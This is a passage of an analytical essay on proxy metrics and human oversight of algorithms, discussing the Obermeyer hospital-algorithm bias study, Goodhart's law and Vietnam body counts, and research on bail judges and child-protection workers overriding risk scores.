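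Both results have the same explanation. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs a year than white patients. All of the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust of the health system and discrimination within it. Black patients who cost the same as white patients were therefore sicker, so better predictions of cost could not have removed the bias.

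The study's most famous figure is that a correction would raise the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. These are shares of the patients above the automatic threshold, though the paper's abstract could give the impression that 17.7% of Black patients received help. The figure comes from a simulation, in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the two were equally healthy at the margin. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the rise to changing the algorithm's target from cost to illness, but the researchers tested that separately, and the effect was smaller. They trained three new algorithms on different targets and looked at the top 3% of scores from each:

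| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, even though all three algorithms predicted all three outcomes reasonably well. Someone had to choose among targets that scored similarly on the usual metrics.

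The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers to test a target that combined health with cost. The new target reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the algorithm, was less accommodating in public. Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* reports the company's response that the study had validated the model as "highly predictive of cost" and that its conclusions were misleading, because hospitals were supposed to add other information, above all the doctor's knowledge of the patient. The study did find that the model predicted cost well, which illustrates premise 1. But Optum's objection relies on human oversight, which the study had also examined. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were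 Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of risk scores, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.83 in the paper's own test). Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

Later work on the same case has mostly strengthened the finding. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the hospital could have used a fairer algorithm without losing accuracy, measured by how ill the selected patients were. In the first of seven random splits of the data, the Black patients selected by the hospital's algorithm had an average of 6.33 chronic conditions, and the white patients had 5.14. With an algorithm that predicted illness, the averages were 7.44 for Black patients and 7.35 for white patients. The paper's statistical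 test supports the conclusion that the disparity could have been cut by 64% with no loss of accuracy for either group.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found that removing inputs from a model improved its selection of patients, though the change would look like a mistake on the usual metrics. Using a synthetic version of the data, they kept cost as the target but removed past spending and demographic details, leaving 128 of 150 inputs. A model with fewer inputs should generally predict cost less well. But at every programme size, this one identified more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients, than the full model did.

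In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) told the US Senate Finance Committee that many of the biased algorithms remained in use after the bias was discovered, and that developers of many cost predictors still claimed that these tools predicted "health needs".

### Goodhart's law and the body count

Nobody in the hospital was trying to raise patients' costs to get them into the programme, but when people do try to raise a number, a reasonable proxy can become a bad one. Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge history of the Vietnam War, describes how American advisers began in 1964 to judge South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched each month. The patrols moved to waters crowded with fishing boats, where they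 could raise their count without lying, and away from the places where they were more likely to find the enemy.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) formalize Goodhart's law in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They write G = M + ξ, where G is the goal, M the measure and ξ the discrepancy between them, and examine G in cases with increasingly high M. Under the weak form of the law, pushing M further becomes useless for the goal, and under the strong form it becomes harmful. The outcome depends on how often ξ takes extreme values. If the measure sometimes overstates the goal enormously, most of the highest scores will be overstatements. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also describes conditions under which the measure stays informative and the goal keeps improving. The risk therefore varies with the measure, and an office can't assume that every target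 will corrupt its proxy.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) reports that the researchers Manheim and Garrabrant divide the ways a proxy can fail into four kinds. The difference between the proxy and the goal may matter in itself, or their relationship may change at extreme values. Raising the proxy may not advance the goal because the proxy does not cause it, and people may game the proxy. The American body count metric in Vietnam had at least the last two problems.

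In Vietnam, the Americans were fighting a guerrilla war and could seldom measure progress by the cities they captured. Their commanders hoped to win by attrition, reaching a "crossover point" where the enemy lost soldiers faster than it could replace them, so they needed to know how many they were killing. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary until 1968, later defended this counting in *In Retrospect*. He conceded that one cannot quantify honour or beauty, but wrote that "things you can count, you ought to count".

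In the Vietnam War, officers who reported low body counts harmed their chances of promotion. According to *The War in Numbers*, exaggeration was common, and some officers counted civilians caught in the crossfire as enemy troops or invented figures. Norman Schwarzkopf, who later commanded US forces against Iraq in 1991, recalled that his superiors told him to make up a number, and that he said 250 to get rid of them. In 1974 the retired general Douglas Kinnard sent a questionnaire to 173 generals who had held command in Vietnam. Of the 64% who replied, 61% described the body counts as "often inflated", according to Frank Jones (2026) of the US Army War College. In Operation Speedy Express, a division reported 10,899 enemy dead but found only 748 weapons, about one for every fifteen deaths reported.

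The totals appear to have been more accurate than popular accounts often suggest. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, puts the error in the overall estimates at no more than 15 or 20%, and *The War in Numbers* agrees that they may not have been too high. They differ over the reason. Askonas holds that the largest share of the count came from artillery and bombing, where assessments were more careful. *The War in Numbers* points out that troops could seldom inspect the bombed areas, so uncounted deaths roughly balanced invented ones, which would make the total's accuracy largely luck. The high command received more than 180 different metrics, so the popular claim that it looked at little besides the totals does not hold up well either.

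The count's main defect, which even a perfectly honest count would have shared, was that it left out how many losses the enemy would accept and how far he could control them by avoiding battle. Pentagon analysts noticed this at the time. Time's *Too Little McNamara?*, a review of a book by two of them, Enthoven and Smith, describes their office's finding that the inflated figures, even if accurate, left the enemy enough men to fight on for years. McNamara had doubts too, and in a secret memorandum of October 1966, which Macmillan's *Reading the American Past* reprints, he told President Johnson that enemy morale had not broken and that he saw no reasonable way to end the war soon.

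The Vietnam case shows that a number can be roughly right and still mislead an organisation about whether it is achieving its purpose. It is weak evidence about algorithms, because people did the counting. It also fits poorly with premise 2, because some of those who saw the problem were specialists in numbers.

### Would a better metric be enough?

A statistician could accept all of this and reply that each fault calls for a better metric. The hospital should predict illness if cost is a poor proxy for need, and the office should report a group separately if an average hides it. Good evidence supports this reply, including the 84% reduction in the hospital case, after which Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that biases of this kind "are fixable". On this view, premise 1 describes bad metrics rather than a limit on metrics in general.

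For some omissions the reply is right. An office can count errors by group, as Amsterdam did, and statisticians can also test a suspect target. Coston's method compares how well an algorithm predicts a permissible outcome with how well it predicts an impermissible one, such as race. If ℓ is the prediction error, the algorithm passes when

E[ℓ(impermissible outcome)] > E[ℓ(permissible outcome)]

for every permissible outcome that the tester has listed. In a trial on university admissions, an algorithm passed for gender, but the test could not establish that it passed for race. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* applies another method to the hospital case and finds that about 1,000 patients are enough to pick out the least biased of the three targets.

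Both methods need a list to work from. Coston's test can show that an algorithm doesn't predict gender without revealing that it predicts who needs an interpreter, and the second method can only rank targets that somebody has proposed. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved the hospital's algorithm, because cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use. That is too pessimistic, because comparing the scores with illness in each racial group is also a validity check, and the algorithm failed it. But the paper is right that the result depends on whether the checker starts by writing down "use" or "need". Obermeyer and colleagues themselves say that producing new targets requires "deep understanding of the domain".

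The right target cannot always be measured. No database records every crime, so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate offending under a range of assumptions. Leaving out the neighbourhood gave better results under some assumptions, and including it did under others. The choice depended on a judgement about policing that could not be resolved with the arrest data.

Even a better metric can be manipulated by people with a stake in the result. In 1967 the Americans in Vietnam introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System, which graded hamlets in six categories by their security and the services they received. These grades were much closer to what the Americans wanted to measure than a body count was, but officers whose careers depended on them could influence them, and often did. The command's estimate of enemy strength was no more reliable. That October it fell from 295,840 to 235,852 because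 the command had stopped counting militias and political staff, even though its figures for guerrillas and support troops had risen.

Legality is hard to measure in a different way. It is uncertain whether the hospital's algorithm was lawful, although *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* holds that it broke no regulator's rule. Auerbach and colleagues explain that under US federal law at the start of 2025, a policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful even without intent. An investigator would ask whether the harm fell disproportionately on the group, whether the policy was necessary for a legitimate purpose, and whether a less discriminatory alternative would serve that purpose. Statistics help with the first and third questions, but they can't determine which purposes are legitimate. Courts also disagree about whether to consider if a disparity is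 large enough to matter in practice. Six federal appeals courts consider this and three oppose doing so, by a count from employment law that Auerbach and colleagues cite.

Even a lawful system may lack legitimacy, meaning that the office has no good claim to treat people this way. A survey could measure whether residents approve of the benefits system, but a large majority might approve of extra checks on a small minority, and that approval would not weaken the minority's complaint. Better predictions do not answer the complaint either. Coston accepts that a failed validity test can lead developers to ask whether the task is suitable for prediction at all, which is a question about how the office should use its power.

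Conflicts between aims are the clearest limit on the statistician's reply, because they remain even when every aim has a good metric. The hospital's programme existed partly to save money, so predicting cost was a reasonable choice for one of its purposes. The algorithm trained on illness found more sickness but captured only 12.1% of costs instead of 16.5%. A manager could combine the two in an index:

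Score = λ × predicted illness + (1 − λ) × predicted cost

with both predictions on a common scale. For any λ between 0 and 1, a statistician can work out who would get a place, how ill they would be and how much they would cost. The data cannot supply λ itself, which states how much illness the hospital is willing to leave untreated in order to save money.

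## Whether technical specialists overlook ethical and strategic problems

A hospital statistician could choose the value of λ that gives the neatest results without noticing that this choice also determines how much illness goes untreated. According to one premise of the argument against specialists, this would be typical, because people trained to optimise technical metrics tend not to look beyond them. But people can also overlook such consequences for reasons unrelated to their training.

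### Training, role and position

Suppose a statistician at the benefits office has worked with the interpreter variable for two years without questioning it. The reason may be her training, which covered regression and error rates but not that a choice of inputs can break the law. It may be her role, because the office judges her by the share of flags that lead to a finding, the variable raises that share slightly, and she has no time for anything else. Or it may be that she works two floors above the counter and never meets applicants or hears from the caseworkers who do.

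The remedy depends on why the specialist fails to raise a problem. If she lacks training, the office should send her on a course or hire someone who has taken one. If her role is the cause, she would return from the course to the same targets, so the office has to change what it rewards and give somebody the time and authority to look for problems. The same remedy applies if she has noticed the problem but is keeping quiet. If she works too far from the people affected, she needs to spend time with applicants and caseworkers, because she wouldn't learn from a course or a bonus what happens to a family when its payments stop.

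### Early studies of technical teams

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) looks closely at how a team decides what to predict. It draws on six months of fieldwork inside a large American internet company, where one of the two researchers worked as a data scientist in 2017 and conducted more than 50 interviews. A subsidiary sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. It hoped to improve the quality of these "leads" so that the dealers would keep buying.

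The team first defined a good lead as someone the particular dealer would finance. Few dealers shared their decisions, so there was too little data to predict them. The team then turned to credit scores, which it had for only about 10% of the people, and only as ranges. The business analysts said that, as a rule of thumb, a score above 500 greatly improved someone's chances of a loan, so the team tried to predict who was above 500. Near that threshold the models did barely better than chance, and the company halted the project.

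The change of target raised an ethical question. Under the original plan, almost everybody had some chance of reaching a dealer, but under the later one, people with credit scores below 500 might never reach any. Passi and Barocas do not consider the original plan clearly better, since predicting the dealers' past choices could reproduce the dealers' prejudices. But nobody explicitly debated the question, and cost and the available data influenced the outcome far more than anyone's moral commitments. The strategy also shifted from keeping dealers happy to struggling with credit scores. When the project failed, a business analyst blamed the difficulty of telling low scores apart rather than the definition of quality.

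This evidence fits premise 2 poorly. The business side took part throughout and supplied the cut-off, so people whose job was not optimisation overlooked the same things.

For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa, most of them in fields such as health, farming and conservation. The interviews covered "data cascades", in which an early data problem causes growing damage later, and 92% of the practitioners had experienced at least one. For 43.4%, a cascade began when technical people made decisions that required knowledge of the field, and for 32.1% it involved conflicting rewards.

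In one Indian project, a model predicted where poachers would strike, but the patrollers disputed the locations. Most past attacks turned out to be missing from the data. If the patrollers had followed the model, they might have crowded into some areas and left others unprotected.

All three explanations appear in these interviews. University courses had used small, clean datasets, so graduates were unprepared for real ones. Papers about models led to jobs and prestige, but work on data did not. Experts in the field mostly collected data or helped after something had gone wrong. Sambasivan and colleagues found a "deep moral commitment to vulnerable groups", so indifference does not explain the failures. The percentages are self-reported, and many of the faults were technical, such as a traffic camera moved by the wind.

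Birhane and colleagues (2022) analysed 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences to find out what researchers say they value. Performance was the most common value, present in 87% of the papers, according to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), which cites the 2021 version of the study. Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), argues that even a technical value such as accuracy is not politically neutral. The hospital's algorithm supports this, since accuracy about cost favoured patients who found it easy to get care. But Birhane and colleagues' study is better evidence of what students of the subject read than of what practitioners overlook. Papers on general methods have no applicants or patients to consider, and the researchers who write them might notice many ethical and strategic problems if they were shown a benefits office.

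### The abstraction traps

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) offers a theory of why technical training might narrow people's view. Computer science students learn early to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore everything else. This habit, called abstraction, lets one method sort both loan applications and X-rays. The paper describes five traps that abstraction creates for people trying to make a system fair.

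The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system in which fairness matters. Suppose a benefits formula flags 7% of the innocent applicants in each of two groups for investigation, and statisticians report that it treats the groups equally. Caseworkers then cancel half of the needless investigations in the first group and a tenth in the second. Although the statisticians' report on the formula is correct, the office investigates 3.5% of innocent applicants in the first group and 6.3% in the second.

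People fall into the portability trap when they move a tool to a setting where its assumptions fail. Programmers are especially prone to this because they admire code that works anywhere. A bank's scoring method may be tolerable when a rejected customer can try another bank, but less so when it is used to decide benefits, because the applicant has only one office to go to.

The formalism trap is the mistake of treating a mathematical definition as the whole meaning of fairness. Selbst and colleagues point out that legality often depends on procedure rather than outcome. Firing someone, for example, may be lawful or unlawful depending on the employer's reason, even though the person loses the job either way. People also disagree about what fairness requires, so anyone who adopts a single formula favors one view over others.

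The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a new system changes the behaviour of the people around it. For example, applicants who hear that asking for an interpreter attracts suspicion may stop asking, and then make more mistakes on their forms. UNICEF's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems* describes the solutionism trap as failing to see that the best solution "may not involve technology". If most findings in the benefits office come from forgotten forms, a clearer letter might achieve more than any score.

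Selbst and colleagues did not count how often specialists fall into these traps, so their paper explains the pattern but does not establish that it is common. Technical training also does not always lead people to overlook these problems, since two of the paper's five authors are computer scientists and the paper criticises their field for its "primarily technical worldview".

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

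Industry practice has changed a lot since those studies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies, published up to August 2025. The reviewers include Barocas and Selbst, who wrote the earlier criticisms, though five of the nine work at Microsoft. Studies from before 2022 often describe developers who had never thought of fairness as relevant to their work, or who found a bias by chance. Since 2023, many practitioners have described established procedures for fairness testing. Some teams now consider possible bias while they are still choosing what to predict, the stage at which Passi and Barocas had seen no such discussion.

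Technical specialists' ignorance of ethical and strategic problems has faded more than the obstacles to addressing them. More than 120 of the 161 studies report that even people responsible for such work lack the necessary knowledge, and more than 120 report that companies give it a low priority. At least 81 studies must report both, so these counts don't show whether training or role matters more. A team's position also matters, because teams usually hear from users indirectly, through customer support or design researchers, and only after settling the main features.

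Part of the knowledge practitioners lack is statistical. Some tried to remove bias by deleting sex from the inputs, although other inputs can carry the same information. Others ran every fairness metric in a software package without understanding what each one measured. A lawyer would have needed to learn some statistics to correct these mistakes.

*Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) shows how specialists can give more weight to a concern they can express as a number than to one they can't. It reports interviews with 15 data scientists in education and health care about how they chose what their models should predict. Several had firm cut-offs for predictive performance. One would continue with a project only if the model reached 0.7 on a common measure of ranking ability, where 0.5 is chance. They were more flexible about validity, which no single number captures.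 A data scientist who wanted to predict complications of diabetes began with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney function. This project was only meant to demonstrate a method, and the data scientist would have been stricter in a clinic.

Others in the study did consider more than the metric. One was building software to mark essays out of six and had adopted the usual measure of accuracy. The most accurate model almost never gave a six, and some students rewrote an essay 30 to 60 times trying to get one. The data scientist then chose a measure that left students some chance of full marks. All 15 participants had graduate training related to the field or at least a year's work in it, so they may have been better able than most to notice such problems.

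Deadlines also have an effect. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of software developers, 14 of the 22 who put release dates first said that this interfered with ethical considerations. Developers who put quality first reported significantly less interference. Only about a third of respondents said they were always clear about how their code affected users. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) describes professionals who keep raising fairness concerns in organisations that prioritise speed and performance metrics, and who feel isolated and worn down. These professionals already recognise the problem, so training them to recognise it would not help.

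Actual progress may be smaller than reported. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) warns that interviewees may overstate what they do about fairness to give the respectable answer, and that people who volunteer for such interviews may care more about fairness than most. Deng and colleagues found only two controlled experiments among the 161 studies they reviewed, and only nine studies with participants from Asia.

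### Attempts to separate the causes

Giving people with the same training different tasks would test the role explanation. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, did something close to this with students. They made up the body mass index and daily steps of 1,786 people, arranging the points so that a simple plot showed a gorilla waving. One group had to test three specific hypotheses and then say what else they could conclude, while the other only had to say what they concluded.

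The students without hypotheses found the gorilla more often, with an odds ratio of 4.8 (33 students, P = 0.034). Yanai and Lercher describe this as almost five times more likely, but that treats odds as probabilities. If 30% of the students with hypotheses had found it, the same ratio would mean that about 67% of those without did, a little over twice the share. *The data-hypothesis conversation* responds to critics who called the design attentional misdirection because it set out to distract people. That distraction makes the experiment relevant to oversight, since a target for the success rate directs attention in much the same way. However, spotting an unlawful input requires some knowledge of the law, whereas the students needed no specialist knowledge to recognise a gorilla.

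The evidence on training is mixed. *Learning to prioritize the public good*, a survey of a representative sample of practising US engineers, found that those whose engineering classes had covered their duties to the public were more likely to have noticed ethical issues at work. Goldenkoff and Cech, in *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?*, put the difference at 30% for noticing issues and 52% for taking action. Training at work or through professional societies made comparatively little difference, and nearly a third of the engineers had never had any. These figures may overstate the effect of the classes, because engineers who already cared about such issues may have been more likely to choose or remember them.

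*Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (Cech, 2014) followed students at four US colleges and argues that their interest in public welfare may decline during the degree. If technical education causes this decline, an ethics lecture would have to counteract the rest of the curriculum.

Nobody seems to have tested the effect of position by experiment. The patrollers in India show what contact can reveal, but they found the fault after the model was in use, when they could easily compare its predictions with what they knew.

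### The case for the specialists

Quantitative specialists exposed several of the best-known failures. The team that revealed the bias in the hospital's algorithm included an economist, and the Pentagon analysts who recognized that the body count was misleading worked with figures for a living. Passi and Barocas cite an article by the statistician Kristian Lum and William Isaac for their point that arrests are a racially biased record of crime. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), a paper by technical researchers, examines whether the US tax authority's models for choosing audits are fair to people with different incomes.

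Some unfairness can be detected only with statistics. If caseworkers read all 700 needless flags in the benefits office, they would find that 150 of the applicants, or 21%, needed an interpreter. That share is alarming because such applicants make up only 5.3% of all those with nothing to find. Caseworkers could not learn this from the flags, since most applicants with nothing to find never reach them. When an office does not record the relevant characteristic, analysts have to estimate the disparity, a problem that *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) addresses. Journalists at ProPublica also needed error rates when they criticised COMPAS, a score that American courts use to assess defendants. They did this statistical work although they had not built the system.

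Professional codes are a weaker defence. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals, urges them in the booklet on its code to develop skills in ethical analysis as well as technical skills. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested the code's effect on 63 students and 105 professional developers by asking them to respond to 11 ethical scenarios. NC State (2018) reported that reading the code beforehand made no significant difference to their responses. It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that summarises software research, reported that participants who knew of a real scandal were less likely to say they would do the same thing, but that sample was very small. The code is poor evidence of how members of the profession behave.

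People in other professions also struggle with these problems. Deng and colleagues cite interviews over several years in which product managers and compliance staff felt unprepared to turn general principles into instructions a technical team could follow. Leaders often resisted work on fairness when it cost money or delayed a launch. In a survey that the review describes, AI practitioners tended to put fairness above performance, while the general public gave more weight to safety and privacy. So technical specialists may care more about fairness than the people expected to correct them.

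Most of the people who exposed unfair systems did not run them, which weakens the best part of this defence. The maker of the hospital's algorithm later repeated the outside researchers' analysis, so it had the data and the skill to find the bias itself. It seems to have lacked a reason to look. The outsiders had similar technical skills but a different job, which suggests that specialists overlook such problems because of their role rather than their training.

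### What is left of premise 2

Premise 2 is false as a claim about statisticians in general, because many of them have found these faults, and some of the faults cannot be found without a statistician. It is much more plausible as a claim about people in narrow jobs. When an organisation judges people by a metric and gives them a deadline, they tend to treat the metric as fixed and everything else as adjustable, and those who object often do so alone.

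The claim about organisations is also well supported, though it is no longer true of every company. In the car-loan project, the technical and business teams both helped choose the target, but neither was responsible for asking whom it would exclude. Even extensive training in philosophy for the data scientists would not have closed that gap.

A more defensible premise is that people asked only to improve a metric tend not to look beyond it, whatever their profession, and that many organisations ask nobody else to look. The benefits office could act on this before hiring anyone, by giving its statistician time to question the inputs, the authority to remove one, and a regular morning at the counter. She would still need to learn some discrimination law. These studies don't show whether a lawyer in her place would catch more, because none of them, including the experiment with AI engineers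 by Cowgill and colleagues, tested lawyers and technical specialists on the same faulty system.

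## What a reviewer can know that the system does not

A lawyer who took over the statistician's job at the benefits office would know things that the system's data do not contain. According to premise 3 of the argument against specialists, supervisors can catch only the faults they have the context to recognise. Many people who favour human oversight also hope that a supervisor with context will correct the system. Premise 3 does not guarantee this, because someone can know a relevant fact and still misjudge how much it matters. Most tests of this hope concern decision-makers' private information about particular cases.

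### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula uses facts such as a professor's age and academic field to estimate a 90% probability that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would now ignore the formula. It doesn't account for broken legs because they were too rare to appear in the researcher's sample, but people can tell without such data that a man with a newly broken leg will probably stay at home.

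The broken-leg case is persuasive because the fact is certain, its effect on the outcome is obvious, and the formula does not already account for it. Few facts in a benefits file or a medical record are like that, and Meehl warned that people see such exceptions too often. Suppose a formula predicts that 110 professors will go to the cinema, and a psychologist overrides it for all of them. The psychologist has correctly recognised that ten have broken legs, and those ten stay at home. The other 100 only looked tired, and 90 of them go to the cinema while ten stay at home. The overrides have corrected 20 predictions and spoiled 90.

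### Bail judges against the algorithm

In the United States, bail judges decide whether defendants go home or stay in jail until trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 of these judges in a large mid-Atlantic city (*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, 2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, 2025). The city's algorithm scores each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommends release or detention. The judges may override it for any reason. In 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020, they overrode 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detention recommendations.

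The study's model separates two kinds of information about a defendant. X is what the judge and the algorithm share, such as the defendant's age and earlier arrests. V is private information, which only the judge has. It includes useful facts, such as an officer's note that the defendant threatens a witness, and useless ones, such as whether the local football team won that week. The algorithm turns X into a risk score, a(X). The judge forms her own estimate of the risk, h, from the score, X and V, and releases the defendant if

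h ≤ τ

where τ is the highest risk she will accept.

A judge may therefore override the algorithm simply because she accepts more or less risk than its designers did. To set such differences aside, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

Δ = M(judge) − M(algorithm)

Here M is the share of released defendants who commit misconduct, which in this study means missing court or being arrested again. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of them commit misconduct, a rate of 17.5%. If only 12 of the 80 defendants the algorithm ranks safest would have committed misconduct, its rate is 15% and Δ is 2.5 percentage points. A more lenient judge might release the 90 defendants the algorithm ranks safest. She would override ten recommendations, but her Δ would be zero because she follows the algorithm's ranking. A negative Δ means a judge's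 overrides make the decisions more accurate.

Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done after release, so M(algorithm) is hard to measure. In this court, the rota largely determined which judge heard a case, so the judges received comparable defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their cases show how such defendants behave when free. The researchers extrapolated from these cases to estimate how the algorithm would have done at each judge's release rate.

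About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and only 10% beat it. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% would have done better to choose at random whom to release, though this estimate has a standard error of 14 points. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, so luck does not explain the differences.

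The estimates imply that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to 14.7%. This comparison makes the judges look worse than they were, because they released only 83% of defendants. If everyone had been released, about 15 of every 100 defendants would have committed misconduct, instead of about 13.

The results were similar when the researchers allowed for other priorities the judges might have had, such as preventing violence, by counting only violent offences or weighting each offence by its cost to society. Angelova and colleagues cite mixed evidence from other professions. Hiring managers who often overrode recommendations hired worse employees. Doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

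The bail study is strong evidence that people with extra information don't generally improve on an algorithm, but its judges had little extra information. They usually decided before the hearing, from a written report and without speaking to the defendant. The hearing took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. A judge who questioned defendants properly might learn much more.

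The researchers also measured success narrowly, because the law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge who released someone because their arrest record reflected heavy policing would get no credit for it if that person was arrested again. The researchers did check racial fairness by comparing the release rates of white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. About a third of the judges produced smaller gaps than the algorithm, and more accurate judges tended to be fairer.

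### What the better judges attended to

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did. They also gave similar weight to the shared information, which Angelova and colleagues showed by building models that imitated each group's decisions using only that information. The two models had nearly identical misconduct rates. The better judges did better than their model and the others did worse than theirs, so the difference between the groups probably comes from how they used private information. Individual results were too noisy to identify the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm, so the group of better judges contains every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%.

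The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people whose reports mentioned an aggravating factor, such as a threat to others, which did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones placed more weight on mental health, drug use and money when deciding whether to impose cash bail, and less on race.

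The better judges also used what they knew differently. They were 9.9 percentage points less likely to set cash bail, which requires a judge to guess what the defendant can afford, and 9.3 points more likely to impose conditions concerning drugs and alcohol. If a defendant is likely to miss court because of an addiction, treatment may help more than cash bail. Private information can therefore help a judge decide how to respond to a risk as well as estimate it.

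The clearest example of a false broken leg is an event unrelated to the defendant being judged. Occasionally a judge heard the case of someone arrested for murder or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Among all the judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants but showed no clear change for white ones. Misconduct among released defendants did not fall noticeably, so the extra detentions seem to have achieved little.

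Years of experience, a law degree and a past as a prosecutor did not predict which judges were better. Former police officers were 24.6 percentage points less likely than other judges to be in the better group. This figure is imprecise because there were only 62 judges, but it is a reason to be cautious about choosing reviewers by their background. Former officers presumably know more about crime than most people, but that knowledge did not make them better at predicting who would come back to court.

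### When the displayed score was wrong

When a teacher or neighbour reports a child in possible danger, child-protection workers must decide quickly whether to send an investigator. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began showing its hotline workers a score from 1 to 20 for each report. The score reflected the predicted risk that the authorities would remove the child from home or receive another report about the child. Some scores were wrong because a technical glitch made the database return zeros for some inputs.

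De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those shown on the workers' screens. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova later reanalysed the episode in a longer paper with the same main title and found a slight automation bias in the cases that needed approval. Even so, the workers made appropriate overrides most of the time, and scores that were too low did not lead them to overlook serious cases.

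This result is more hopeful than the one from the bail courts, and the workers' sources of information may explain the difference. They had the caller's account, which the tool did not use, and they could look at the administrative records behind the score. A worker who saw a criminal record on one screen and a surprisingly low score on another had good reason to trust the record. Such a worker would need only a separate view of the same facts, not private information. The glitch was usually mild, since most of the displayed scores were equal or close to the correct ones. It was also a technical fault, so the workers' success does not show that they would have noticed a correctly calculated score that was unfair.

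### What social workers add to a risk score

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool, covering 4,681 cases in Colorado. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could consult a score predicting whether the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in these families than in the control group. The overall number of investigations did not increase.

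The score came from past child-welfare records that the workers could already read, so it contained no new facts. It seems to have saved them from piecing together a family's history. Judging by their meeting notes, teams with the score seem to have paid more attention to matters it did not cover, such as who lived in the household and what had recently changed. The gains were largest in complicated cases, including those where workers had expressed uncertainty.

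The workers did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills suggest that they considered how much good another investigation would do, whereas the score only predicted how much danger the child was in. A family with a long history may be at high risk but already have a social worker who visits every week, so another investigation would do little good. A worker who decides not to investigate that family may be right even if the prediction is accurate.

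The trial compared workers who had a score with workers who did not, so it shows directly that the score helped. The evidence that workers improved on the score is less direct, because leaving decisions to the algorithm alone was legally and practically impossible, and Grimon and Mills had to estimate what it would have done. They estimate that workers with the score probably did better than the algorithm alone would have, and probably treated Hispanic and low-income families more fairly. The measured reductions in the gaps between groups of children were not statistically significant by the usual standard.

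*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial, covering 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, that supports the same conclusion. When supervisors could see a score, they arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and fewer new reports of maltreatment followed. The supervisors' other decisions hardly changed, and there was no evidence that racial gaps widened. Here too, people made the final decision in both groups, so the trial cannot isolate what their own knowledge contributed.

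### Good reasons and convenient ones

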